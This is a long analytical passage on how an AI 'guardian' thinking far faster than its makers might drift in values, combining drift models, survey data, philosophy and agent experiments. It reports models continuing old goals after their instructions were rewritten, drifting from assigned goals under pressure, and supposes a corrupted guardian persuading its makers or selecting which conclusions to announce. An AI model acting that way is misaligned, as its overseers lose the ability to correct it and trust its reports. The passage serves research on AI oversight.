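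Model collapse is the decline of models that train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Research on it suggests that isolation need not lead to collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models tend to collapse if generated data replace the original data, but not if the training set keeps both. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes the original data as an anchor that stops a model's averages and variety from drifting without limit.

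A fast guardian would have its original data too, but at k = 1,000, it would have only one year of news to correct a thousand years of thinking. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) examines a simplified version of this problem, in which a statistical model repeatedly refits itself to a growing pile of real and generated data without knowing which is which. The paper gives a criterion for when the model collapses, and the model can avoid collapse even as the real data vanish.

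However, this kind of anchor preserves the data but not their interpretation. A guardian could reread its original instructions every subjective day and still interpret them using its latest idea of who counts as a person.

The bottleneck objection is therefore right about learning and wrong about reflection.

### The change budget

People, organisations and software all change as they interact with the world, and they can usually absorb some change without becoming something else. Sandberg calls the amount they can absorb a change budget. He argues that the amount of change matters rather than the time it takes, so a system that processes information faster puts more strain on its budget.

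If a guardian thinks k times as fast as a human and its values change at a steady rate r per subjective year, it will use up a budget B of change in B / (r × k) calendar years. Suppose it can absorb ten serious revisions of its values and makes one per century of thinking. The budget would last a thousand years at human speed, but only one year at k = 1,000. Sandberg doesn't give the budget a unit or size. He writes that which parts of an identity are important depends on the system and the observer.

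He adds that a change may be acceptable if it happens gradually but not if it happens all at once, so pace does matter. With a fast guardian, the same change can be gradual for the guardian and sudden for its makers. Five revisions spread over 500 subjective years might seem slow and well considered to the guardian, but its makers would see all five within six months and might think somebody had replaced it.

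A person can change some of their values and keep their identity. A woman who becomes a vegetarian, for example, is still the same person. A guardian might stay well within its change budget and still alarm its makers by changing its mind about a single question, such as who counts as a person.

### When parts of a guardian drift apart

A guardian with computers on several continents might not remain a single mind. In a 2011 argument, very fast minds are likened to human societies before modern communications. When messages took months to cross a continent, groups developed new ideas and customs faster than they could share them, so their languages and cultures grew apart. Telegraphs, telephones and the internet cut the delay to a fraction of a second, and cultures began to converge. Faster minds would reverse this, because each site could again develop its own ideas before hearing from the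 others.

This seems to be a problem only at extreme speeds. A message to the far side of the Earth and the reply take about 0.2 seconds. At k = 1,000, that is about three subjective minutes, which makes for a slow conversation but is hardly long enough for two sites to develop different values. At k = 1,000,000, it is over two subjective days, still short compared with the months that separated human societies. The delay would reach a subjective month only at a k of about 13 million.

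At a millionfold speed-up, a connection's bandwidth may matter more than its delay. A gigabyte-per-second link would deliver only a kilobyte per subjective second, about as much as an old telephone modem. One site could tell the others that it now regarded stored copies as people, but it couldn't send them all the reasoning behind that view. By the end of one calendar day, each site would have done about 2,700 years of thinking, most of which the others had never seen.

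Sandberg points out that the same thing may have different prices in different places when a trading system is too large and fast for its parts to stay synchronized. A guardian's values could likewise differ between sites. Its makers could prevent this by keeping it in one building or running it more slowly. Even if they did neither, sites that started with the same values might reach similar conclusions.

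### Four simple models of drift

Even if drift depends only on thinking, it need not be proportional to the amount of thinking. Four simple models show how much this matters. In each, t is calendar time in years and s = kt is subjective time in years. Suppose the makers can score a guardian's values in points, starting from zero, and would want to step in after a change of 10 points. The parameters are illustrative.

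**Steady trend.** The guardian's values move in one direction at a constant rate r, so

change = r × s.

The simple formula for drift before anyone responds assumes this model. If values drift by r = 0.01 points per subjective year, a mind thinking 1,000 times faster than a human (k = 1,000) drifts 10 points in one calendar year, a change that would take 1,000 years at human speed.

**Random walk.** Each year of thinking moves the values a little, but in a random direction, so many of the movements cancel out. The typical change is

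σ × √s,

where σ is the typical change in one subjective year. With σ = 0.1, the values again typically move one point in the first century. After a thousand subjective years, however, the typical change is only 3.2 points, and it takes 10,000 to reach 10 points. At k = 1,000 that is ten calendar years. A thousandfold increase in speed makes the typical change only about 32 times as large.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training on a model's own output as a random walk, in which larger samples mean smaller steps. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes how bias in the training can also push the walk in one direction. A guardian's values might also combine random change with a trend, and the random change would hide the trend at first. With the parameters above, the trend overtakes the typical random change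 only after (σ/r)² = 100 subjective years. People who watched a human-speed guardian for ten years would see mostly random change. At k = 1,000, the trend would overtake it after about five weeks.

**Mean reversion.** The values still wander at random, but something pulls them back, and it pulls harder the further they have gone. The typical change is

σ × √((1 − exp(−2θs)) / 2θ),

where θ is the strength of the pull. It can't grow beyond σ / √(2θ). With σ = 0.1 as before and θ = 0.01 per subjective year, this limit is about 0.7 points, so the makers would rarely have reason to worry. The typical change gets within 5 per cent of the limit after about 116 subjective years. Thinking at k = 1,000 brings this forward from 116 calendar years to about six weeks, but it doesn't raise the limit.

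This is reassuring only if the pull is towards the original values. The pull might instead be towards an attractor, a state that a process tends to approach from many starting points. If the attractor were 10 points away and the pull were equally strong, a guardian at k = 1,000 would cover 99 per cent of the distance in six months, while one at human speed would cover half of one per cent. Speed would then matter a great deal, though the guardian's values would stop changing once they reached the attractor.

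**Rare switches.** The values stay the same for a long time and then change all at once, perhaps because the guardian has found an argument that overturns an old belief. If switches occur at a constant average rate λ, the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−λs).

Suppose λ is one switch per 10,000 subjective years. The chance of a switch within ten calendar years is then 0.1 per cent at human speed and 63 per cent at k = 1,000. A guardian could pass every test for years and then change completely between two tests. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) uses a similar model for the reliability of automated systems, which jump at random between a normal state and worse ones. Systems in that model can also recover, but a guardian might not, because it might defend its new values as firmly as it had defended the old ones.

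| Model | Human speed, 10 years | k = 1,000, 1 year | k = 1,000, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend (change) | 0.1 points | 10 points | 100 points |
| Random walk (typical change) | 0.3 points | 3.2 points | 10 points |
| Mean reversion to the original values (typical change) | 0.3 points | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| Rare switches (chance of at least one) | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Under every model, a guardian thinking at human speed gives its makers little to worry about within ten years. At k = 1,000 the models' results differ widely, so knowing how fast a guardian thinks and how much its values have changed so far is not enough to predict further change.

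The effect of running many copies also depends on how values change. If the values of 100 copies wandered independently, their average would typically wander only a tenth as far as one copy's values. If values instead changed through rare switches, at least one of 100 copies at k = 1,000 would almost certainly switch within a year. The other copies might overrule it, unless it convinced them with its new argument.

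### Evidence that could choose between the models

Present AI systems offer some clues. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions at least 30 times each and divided their errors into bias and variance. Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, like a steady trend, and variance is the part that differs between them, like a random walk. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The paper suggests that variance builds up over a chain of steps unless something corrects it. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers.

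These results fit a random walk better than a steady trend. But they come from single tasks, not years of reflection, and noise can hide a trend over a short period. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, variance made up a slightly smaller share of the error in most of them. They worry that if developers train a model towards the wrong goal, bias will make up most of the error as models become more capable.

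Other evidence looks more like mean reversion. *Drift No More?* (2025) fits a mean-reverting model to long conversations with language models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning can move a model's answers back towards good behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on examples of which 75 per cent were harmful. On questions about self-interest, its rate of aligned answers had drifted by 21 percentage points when it answered immediately, but by only 5 points when it first reasoned for 256 tokens. For a model fine-tuned without harmful examples, the rate rose from 84 to 97 per cent when it could reason for up to 4,096 tokens.

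This counts against the idea that more thinking always means more drift. But at the human rate for clipped thought, 4,096 tokens are about eight minutes of thinking, and a guardian might think for centuries. The reasoning also hid the effect of the harmful training without removing it, since the same model still showed the drift when it answered without reasoning first. Makers who let a guardian reason before every test could miss most of a change in its values.

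A better test would follow many copies of a system and measure their values repeatedly as their subjective time increased. If the average moved in proportion to s, that would point to a trend. If the spread between copies grew in proportion to √s, their values would be following a random walk. If the spread levelled off, something would be pulling the values back. If values changed through rare switches, most copies would keep their original values and a few would end up with very different ones. Panel surveys, which question the same people over many years, allow a similar comparison for human values.

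The same experiment could separate the effects of thinking speed, news and saved conclusions. Researchers could run some copies faster than others for the same number of calendar months, give news to only half of them, and prevent some from saving their conclusions. If the faster copies changed no more than the slower ones, that would be evidence against the third premise.

Rare switches would be the hardest to rule out. To be 95 per cent confident that they happen less than once in 10,000 subjective years, researchers would need to observe about 30,000 subjective years without one. That would take a single system at k = 1,000 30 calendar years. A thousand copies could do it in 11 days, but each would have thought for only 30 subjective years, too little time to reach a switch that depended on an argument that took subjective centuries to develop.

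## What long human lives and histories suggest about long reflection

Nobody has ever thought for a thousand years, so the closest evidence comes from adult lives and from history. Adult lives show how much one mind changes over a few decades. History covers many centuries, but with different people in each.

In 1972, more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a regular poll of American opinion, dropped the question. If attitudes can change that much in thirty years, an AI guardian that thinks for a thousand might seem almost certain to end up with values its makers wouldn't recognise.

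Public opinion can change even if nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. A guardian that thinks for a thousand years without a break is one mind, so we should first ask how much one mind changes.

### How often adults change their minds for good

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compared two accounts of how a person answers the same question year after year. Under "active updating", people start from their last answer and adjust it for whatever has influenced them since, so a change lasts until something else moves them. Under "settled dispositions", people have a fixed tendency acquired earlier in life, and new influences move them only temporarily. Active updating resembles a random walk or a trend, and settled dispositions resemble very strong mean reversion.

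To tell the two apart, Kiley and Vaisey used interviews from 2006 to 2014 in which the General Social Survey questioned the same adults three times over four years. They predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

E(y<sub>3</sub>) = α + φβy<sub>2</sub> + (1 − φ)βy<sub>1</sub>.

Here y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub> and y<sub>3</sub> are the three answers, α is a constant, β measures how predictable people are overall, and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. If people only fluctuate around a settled view, an answer from four years ago predicts the latest one as well as an answer from two years ago does, and φ is 0.5. If changes last, the more recent answer predicts it better, and φ rises towards 1.

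Kiley and Vaisey ran this test on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. For most, φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40 per cent showed no sign of lasting change. One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have repeated their new answer in the third interview. In fact 147 did, so about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, showed evidence of a lasting change.

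There were exceptions in two areas where the outside world had changed. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, in years when leading politicians were changing their own positions. Confidence in the executive branch had a φ of 0.95 in the one group whose first two interviews fell on either side of a change of president. The wording of that question was the same, but it now referred to a different administration.

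In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley analysed the same questions with a method that made fuller use of all three answers. They treated each group of respondents separately, which gave 536 sets of data. The settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of them and the updating model in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every group for only three questions, which asked whether people read a newspaper, had a gun at home and went to bars.

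These are all habits or possessions, and Kiley and Vaisey think such changes last because something outside the person's head supports them. A gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it, and someone who starts going to church makes friends there. A guardian's changes could have much stronger support. Once it has written into its memory that stored copies are people, and has reinforced the archive, it will reread that conclusion every time it consults its memory. Human opinions may be settled partly because people forget the arguments that briefly moved them.

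The test also can't detect a change that everybody shares. If everybody's opinion had shifted by the same amount in the same direction, the constant α would have absorbed the shift and φ would have stayed at 0.5. The makers of a guardian would most fear this kind of change, a steady trend shared by every copy. The second analysis gives some reassurance, because a model with no lasting individual change and no shift in the average fitted 83 per cent of the data sets acceptably. However, four years is a short time to look for a slow trend.

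### Small changes over a very long time

Longer surveys do find lasting change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, examined 428 measures from six long-running surveys in five countries, and found that people's attitudes and values keep changing persistently as they go through life. The changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. According to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, they came to only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread. Two people picked at random typically differ by about 1.1 of them.)

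Edelmann and colleagues then worked out how much of the lasting variation in people's answers, excluding short-term fluctuation and error, came from change during the survey. Across 609 questions, that share averaged just under 10 per cent and was never more than 26 per cent. It usually fell when they left out each person's last interview, which suggests that lasting changes add up the longer people live.

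Over a thousand years, the total drift depends heavily on how the changes from each decade add up. A mind that kept moving in one direction at 0.07 standard deviations per decade would move 7 standard deviations, more than the gap between almost any two people in a survey. If it moved the same amount each decade but in a random direction, it would typically end up only 0.7 from where it started, which is less than the usual gap between two strangers. At k = 1,000, either change would take one calendar year. Surveys follow people for a few decades at most, so they can't show which pattern is more realistic, and no one has lived long enough to drift 7 standard deviations at this rate.

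Changes of mind might also be sudden. Edelmann and colleagues assumed that each person's views move in a straight line over time, so their method counts part of any abrupt conversion as noise. If the 18 people who changed their minds about abortion did so abruptly, and everyone has the same chance of such a switch, that chance would be about 0.4 per cent a year. Over fifty years of adult life, the chance of at least one switch would be 18 per cent, so most people would seem settled until they died. Over a thousand years it would be 98 per cent, so a value that looks fixed in most human lives could still be very unlikely to last that long.

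Human years are a poor unit for this calculation, though. People spend most of a decade working, sleeping and looking after each other, and may think about abortion for a few hours in all. A guardian that spent a subjective decade on one moral question would reflect on it far more than anyone in these surveys. But Lersch connects change with events such as life transitions, and a guardian doesn't become a parent or retire. Human rates of change could therefore underestimate or overestimate how fast a guardian's values would change, and the surveys do not separate the effects of reflection from those of events.

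### A millennium of history is many minds

If most adults keep most of their views, societies must change largely as younger generations replace older ones. Kiley and Vaisey contrast two causes that gained support in the United States. Many people changed their minds about gay marriage, but support for legal marijuana grew mainly through generational replacement.

The same pattern appears in fiction over a much longer period. Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, studied 10,830 works published between 1880 and 1999. They tested whether a book's publication date or its author's birth year better explained where the book fell in the literary changes of that period. Birth year was the better explanation for 54.7 per cent of the variation that time could explain. Writers did change during their careers, but the pace of change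 fell steeply with age. Literary habits are not moral values, but writers who pick up a style in youth and keep it for life behave much as the survey respondents did with their opinions.

A thousand years of history contains about forty generations. In each one, children learn their values from adults and may learn something the adults never intended. A single mind that thinks for a thousand years doesn't repeat childhood. It also does far less thinking than a society, since the eight billion people now alive collectively live through a thousand years about every four seconds. The difference between medieval morality and our own is therefore weak evidence of how far a single guardian's values would drift through thinking.

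Human history is more relevant to a guardian that keeps replacing itself with successors. Suppose the guardian trains a new version on its own decisions every week and then hands over to it. The first version protects an archive of stored copies because they might restore someone after an accident. The second trains on thousands of examples of its predecessor guarding the archive, and learns that the archive is worth guarding. The third learns that whatever is in the archive must be a kind of person. None of the three changed its mind, so a test that followed any one of them from start to finish would have shown stable values. At this rate, forty generations would pass in about nine months.

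Human generations also differ because they grow up in different worlds. This source of drift would be absent if each new version of a guardian learned only from the one before it. Drift would then depend on how faithfully each version learned.

### Lives longer than any on record

Philosophers have imagined very long lives to ask what makes someone the same person over time. In *Survival and Identity* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis considered Methuselah, who in the Bible lives to be 969. Lewis supposed that new memories gradually crowd out old ones, so that at 150 Methuselah remembers almost nothing from before he was 20. His opinions and character at 90 have nearly vanished by 220, and those at 220 have nearly vanished by 350. At k = 1,000, a change that takes Methuselah 130 years would take 47 days.

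Lewis wanted to defend two claims about what matters in survival. One is that it is the continuity of a person's mental life, with later thoughts and traits growing out of earlier ones. The other is that it is identity, meaning that the same person lives on. Ordinary lives have both, but Methuselah's seems to have continuity without identity, because each day grows smoothly out of the day before and yet the old man has almost nothing in common with the young one. Lewis replied that being the same person can be a matter of degree. We can draw a sharp boundary if we want one, for example by deciding that stages of a life more than 137 years apart belong to different persons. But another number would do as well, and any boundary has odd results, such as many overlapping persons sharing Methuselah's room on his 300th birthday.

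The makers of a guardian would face the same difficulty in judging whether it was still the guardian they had built. If they compared it only with last week's version, they could find almost no change each week until nothing of the original was left. They would have to compare it with the first version to see the loss, and then decide how much loss was too much. Sandberg leaves the size of his change budget open for a similar reason.

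Lewis stipulated how fast Methuselah changes, however, and the surveys suggest a slower pace. At 0.07 standard deviations per decade, an opinion would move about 0.9 standard deviations in 130 years, even if it always moved in the same direction. Methuselah changes so much partly because he forgets. A guardian could keep a perfect record of everything it had ever thought, but that would help less than it seems to, because a former believer can still remember the creed and exactly how it felt to believe it.

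In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams wrote about a shorter imaginary life, that of Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir keeps her at 42 for three hundred years, until everything that could happen to a woman of her character has happened to her. She becomes bored and cold, stops taking the elixir and dies. Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would face a version of her problem. If their character stays the same, they will use up the desires that gave them a reason to go on. If it changes enough to supply new desires, it is unclear why the person they are now should care about that future life.

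For a guardian, Williams's argument becomes a choice between stagnation and drift, which resembles Vinge's contrast between the mind that becomes a tape loop and the mind that outgrows itself. A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explains the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's point that the argument applies to very long lives as much as to endless ones. Makropulos tires of life after three centuries, which a guardian at k = 1,000 would live through in 110 days.

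In reply to Williams, the American philosopher John Martin Fischer argued that some desires never wear out, because people can return to good food, music or friendship again and again if they leave enough time in between. Others reply that whether a long life becomes unbearable depends on the person's psychology. Both replies apply well to a guardian. Its central desire is to protect people, which it can never finish doing because new people keep being born, and its makers don't have to make it capable of boredom. A guardian could therefore keep the same purpose for a very long time without stagnating, although, like the guardian with the archive, it could still change its mind about who the people were.

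### Whether a fast mind would become set in its ways

Adults may change so little partly because their views are largely set when they are young. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) describes the theory that people go through "sensitive windows" early in life, when family and friends have a lasting influence on their politics, and that they become much harder to change afterwards. Kiley and Vaisey found some support for this. Younger adults showed lasting change in how liberal or conservative they considered themselves, but people over 30 did not. On a few questions, though, older people were more likely to make a lasting change. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because the question had only recently begun to concern them.

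Nobody knows whether a guardian would have such a window, or when it would close. If the window closes in people because their brains mature, there is little reason to expect the same in a machine. But if experience itself makes a mind less flexible, a fast guardian might settle after very little calendar time.

The economist Robin Hanson expects experience to have this effect on emulated brains. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he argues that an emulation's mind would become less flexible with subjective age even though its body never aged, much as large computer programs become harder to modify after years of changes. He expects that emulations would have to retire after a career of perhaps one or two subjective centuries, and that younger copies would replace them. At k = 1,000, that career would last about five to ten weeks.

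Hanson's claim is a forecast about minds that don't exist, and he was mainly concerned with how well they would do their jobs. If he is right, a guardian built from an emulated brain might drift for a few weeks and then hardly at all. It would also become worse at dealing with new situations, so its makers would be tempted to replace it. They could use a saved copy of its younger self, which would have its original values but start drifting again, or train a new successor, which would bring back the problem of generations.

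Edelmann and colleagues suggest that college may also settle people's views. They compared Americans with and without a college degree, and lasting change played a smaller part among the graduates on more than 80 per cent of the questions. But they warn that age, class and other differences between the groups could explain the result. An AI guardian that had read everything before it started running might likewise have few surprises left, though it could still discover consequences that nobody had written down.

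### Whether careful reasoners end up agreeing

Even a large drift might be harmless if everyone who reflected carefully for long enough came to the same moral conclusions, whatever they believed at the start. A thousand guardians would then come to agree, and their makers would reach the same conclusions later if they had enough time.

Some philosophers build this hope into their account of what values are. Idealizing subjectivism holds that you ought to value what you would value if you were better informed and had thought everything through. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this something like his own best guess, but raises three problems. The view may be circular, because people need values to decide what counts as a better version of themselves. It gives no single answer if different ways of idealizing the same person lead to different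 values. It can also encourage passivity, because people who treat their true values as something their ideal self would discover may overlook that they have to make some of those values by choosing.

The second problem matters most for a guardian. Imagine two copies of the guardian that start with identical values. The first begins with the patient under anaesthetic and concludes, as the original guardian did, that a stored copy of a person is a person too. The second begins with the plans of a house, which contain everything a builder needs but which nobody would call a house, and concludes that a stored copy is only a plan for a person. When they later hear each other's examples, the first guardian answers that houses, unlike people, have no interests, and the second answers that the patient, unlike the stored copy, has a living body. Both have reasoned carefully and consistently, and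 neither has a reason to change its conclusion.

Reflection is path-dependent if the order in which someone considers arguments affects the conclusions they end up with. A simple game of chance shows how this can happen. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats. After many draws, the share of red balls stops changing much. It may settle near 20 per cent in one game and near 85 per cent in another, and before the first draw every final share is equally likely. Most of the difference comes from the first few draws, when one extra ball still changes the odds a lot.

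A guardian's values could settle in the same way, changing quickly at first, then slowly, then not at all. That wouldn't show its makers that it had found the right answer, because a second guardian could have settled just as firmly on different values. Some conversations between present AI systems also end up in an attractor, which doesn't by itself make the attractor correct. To find evidence of convergence, we would have to compare minds that started with different values and reasoned independently.

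Human history offers few such comparisons, because people influence each other. Most Americans came to accept interracial marriage after living through the same events and growing up with the same films, schools and laws, so they did not each reach that view independently. A thousand copies of a guardian might all agree because they copied one another, or because they share a mistake from their common training.

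In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss the prospects for convergence. An earlier essay had argued that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people can reach a narrow target if they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are everywhere because engineers were aiming for flight. It therefore matters whether anyone will aim for the best future. In his summary of the essay, MacAskill asks how far there will be "widespread, accurate, and motivational moral convergence".

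Any of the three conditions could fail separately. People could agree on a falsehood, a few could find the truth without persuading the rest, or everyone could see what was right and not care enough to do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that all three will hold. If there is a correct morality, it may be too alien for people to want to follow. If there isn't, people who start with different values are unlikely to arrive at the same very specific ones. They have more hope for partial agreement combined with trade, in which groups with different values bargain for what each cares about most, though they worry that threats and extortion could destroy the gains.

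Bargaining works best when each side has something the other needs. A guardian powerful enough to stop every catastrophe may need very little from the people it protects, so they could not count on trade to make up for a disagreement about values. Partial convergence on values would still help. If every careful reasoner rejected torture but some disagreed about stored copies, the makers could expect a guardian's reflection to be safe on torture but not on stored copies. However, they would have to know in advance which questions careful reasoners would agree on. They can't learn this from the survey evidence, because people who have never changed their minds may never have heard the right argument.

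### When the guardian may be right

Suppose that in 1972, some of the 40 per cent of Americans who wanted to ban interracial marriage had built an AI guardian and given it their values. If the guardian refused to enforce such a ban after centuries of subjective time, its values would have drifted, but it would be right to refuse.

The makers could ask the guardian for its reasons, but five hundred years of thought at 380 words a minute comes to about a hundred billion words. A person reading day and night at 300 words a minute would need more than six centuries to read them. In practice the makers would read a summary, which the guardian would have to write, and they might find it completely convincing.

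Whether that should reassure them depends on how likely they would be to find it convincing if the guardian had gone wrong. Let E stand for what they observe, namely that the guardian disagrees with them and has an argument they can't answer. By Bayes' rule,

odds of improvement after E = odds before E × P(E | improved) / P(E | corrupted).

A mind that argues far better than its makers could produce an argument they can't answer in either case. The probability of seeing such an argument is then close to one in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is also close to one, and the argument gives the makers almost no evidence about which case they are in.

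Some disagreements are easier to judge. Carlsmith notes that people can make ordinary mistakes about how to get something they already value. If the guardian reports that its scans could never restore anyone, the makers can test the claim, and they will agree about what to do if it is true. But a test like this can't show whether a stored copy is a person.

The makers could also check who benefits from the guardian's conclusions. A corrupted guardian is more likely than an improved one to conclude that it needs more power, so that conclusion should lower their trust in it. They should trust it a little more if it reaches a conclusion that goes against its own interests. But a guardian that understood this rule could choose which conclusions to announce.

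People's own sense of what wisdom looks like may not help much either. They often trust someone slightly wiser than themselves because they have seen older friends turn out to be right. That experience comes entirely from human lives, in which opinions move by a fraction of a standard deviation in a decade. Nobody has met a mind that spent five centuries on one question, so people have had no chance to learn how to tell whether such a mind is wise or badly mistaken.

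The makers could avoid having to judge changes in the guardian's values by building one whose values never change. In 1972, this would have left them with a guardian that kept enforcing the ban on interracial marriage long after their grandchildren had begun marrying whom they liked.

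## What long runs of present AI systems show

Researchers can run a language model from the same starting point hundreds of times to see whether it behaves the same way each time, which nobody can do with a human life. They can give it a goal and watch how well it keeps to it, or leave it talking to a copy of itself and see where the conversation ends up. These experiments are the closest anyone has come to watching an AI run for a long time without correction.

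### Holding on to a goal

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model's system prompt (the standing instructions it reads first) gave it a goal, such as limiting the carbon emissions of companies in the fund. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model then received emails from dissatisfied investors and news of more profitable rivals. None of these messages contained an explicit instruction to change its goal.

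The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of its budget that a model put into suitable companies, compared with when it was under no pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent counts as a drift of 0.2, and the maximum is 1. With profit as the goal and pressure to cut emissions, the four models' average drift over 20 runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With low emissions as the goal and pressure to make money, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Adding a few sentences to the system prompt to tell the model that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" removed most of the drift, so much of it may have come from models that were unsure how strictly to take a vague instruction.

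A harder version of the experiment told the models to make money first, as a means to an end, and to go back to cutting emissions once the fund reached a target. The setup resembles the case of the guardian with the archive, which came to value a means as an end. The money-making phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or over 90,000 tokens, and the researchers measured drift over the next ten quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of making money. Across 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought, and in the hardest runs it only failed to sell a little of what it already held.

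The models generally drifted more by keeping old investments than by making wrong new ones. A guardian might drift the same way, by never taking down something it built for a purpose that has passed.

Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the record of the money-making phase. When they replaced it with a single token repeated to the same length, the models drifted much less, with one exception. The amount of text between the original goal and the decision therefore seems to matter little. When they replaced the models' own replies with random text, drift rose with the number of random replies. The models seem to copy whatever they appear to have been doing so far. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

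If the explanation is right, a model that acts faster should drift this way sooner, because it builds up a record of actions to copy in less time. The drift looks more like habit than reflection, but habit can also change how a model describes its goal. At the end of the runs that combined the temporary goal with pressure to make money, GPT-4o mini usually described its goal as something close to making money.

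### Drift that passes from one agent to the next

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, among them GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used a more explicit system prompt, with profit as the goal. Apart from minor fluctuations, the newer models did not drift in 30 quarters of pressure. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still did.

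Most of the newer models struggled more when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run for 30 quarters and allowed to drift. Each new model could read the full record of its predecessor's decisions and ran the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and mostly made it worse. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before they answer did better. They usually identified the right goal but still had trouble getting the fund back to it. In the hardest takeover, which followed a 32-quarter temporary goal, many models put new money into the right companies but never sold the wrong ones. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all the trading tests.

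In the earlier example, a guardian passed drift on by training a successor every week, but in this experiment a record of past decisions was enough. A new version of a guardian would probably read its predecessor's records, because it would need them to do the job.

A model can also continue its past behavior despite new instructions. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. Makers who tried to correct a guardian by rewriting its instructions might find that it kept acting as it had before.

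These results depend on the task. In a simulated emergency department, where the models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues think this is because sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than running a fund. A guardian's work would be far more complicated than either.

### Drift towards trained values

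Training gives a model general tendencies, such as caution about security, that can conflict with the goals in its system prompt. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 twelve programming tasks in random order and instructed them to put one value ahead of another. The code contained comments favoring the opposite priority, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice about legal penalties. The researchers ran each combination ten times.

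When the instruction put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini followed it at first, but by the ninth task it broke the instruction in every run. It showed no such drift when the instruction put security first and the comments argued for efficiency. Privacy had a similar effect. Told to pass on user records without making them anonymous, GPT-5 mini complied if the code contained no arguments against doing so, but almost never if it did. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted most clearly away from privacy, towards keeping the data useful.

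GPT-5 mini followed its instructions at first, but by the end it was following its training instead. In the terms of the four drift models, it moved towards an attractor, which was a set of values it already had. Whether this would be reassuring in a guardian depends on whether its makers got the instructions or the training right. If they had trained it well and then gave it a bad order, the drift would be an improvement. But anyone who could write a comment in the code could exploit the same drift, for example by inventing a security problem.

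Some of what looked like drift was probably error. When the instruction was to write passwords directly into the code, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it increasingly often, even without pressure. A second check, in which another model looked for deliberate violations, did not confirm these cases, so Saebo and colleagues suspect that the agents simply failed to follow the instruction. A guardian that forgets an instruction may act the same way as one that has turned against it, but the makers would want to respond differently to each.

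### Conversations that level off

In these experiments, a model either followed its goal or didn't. *Drift No More?* instead measures how far a model's writing departs from what a stronger model, GPT-4.1, would have written at the same point in a conversation. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if both models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions move apart.

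In one task, models had to rewrite a passage eight times in exactly three bullet points and a formal tone, while a user asked for more and more informality. In another, they played airline passengers or shoppers with a fixed aim for about ten turns. The divergence from GPT-4.1 did not keep growing in either task. To estimate where it would settle, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes between turns:

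D<sub>t+1</sub> − D<sub>t</sub> = a + bD<sub>t</sub>,

where D<sub>t</sub> is the divergence at turn t. If b is negative, a high divergence tends to be followed by a fall, and the average change is zero at the level −a/b. The researchers also tested whether reminding the models of their original instructions would lower that level. The table gives the results for two models in the rewriting task.

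| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | no | −1.43 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | yes | −2.44 | 17.6 |
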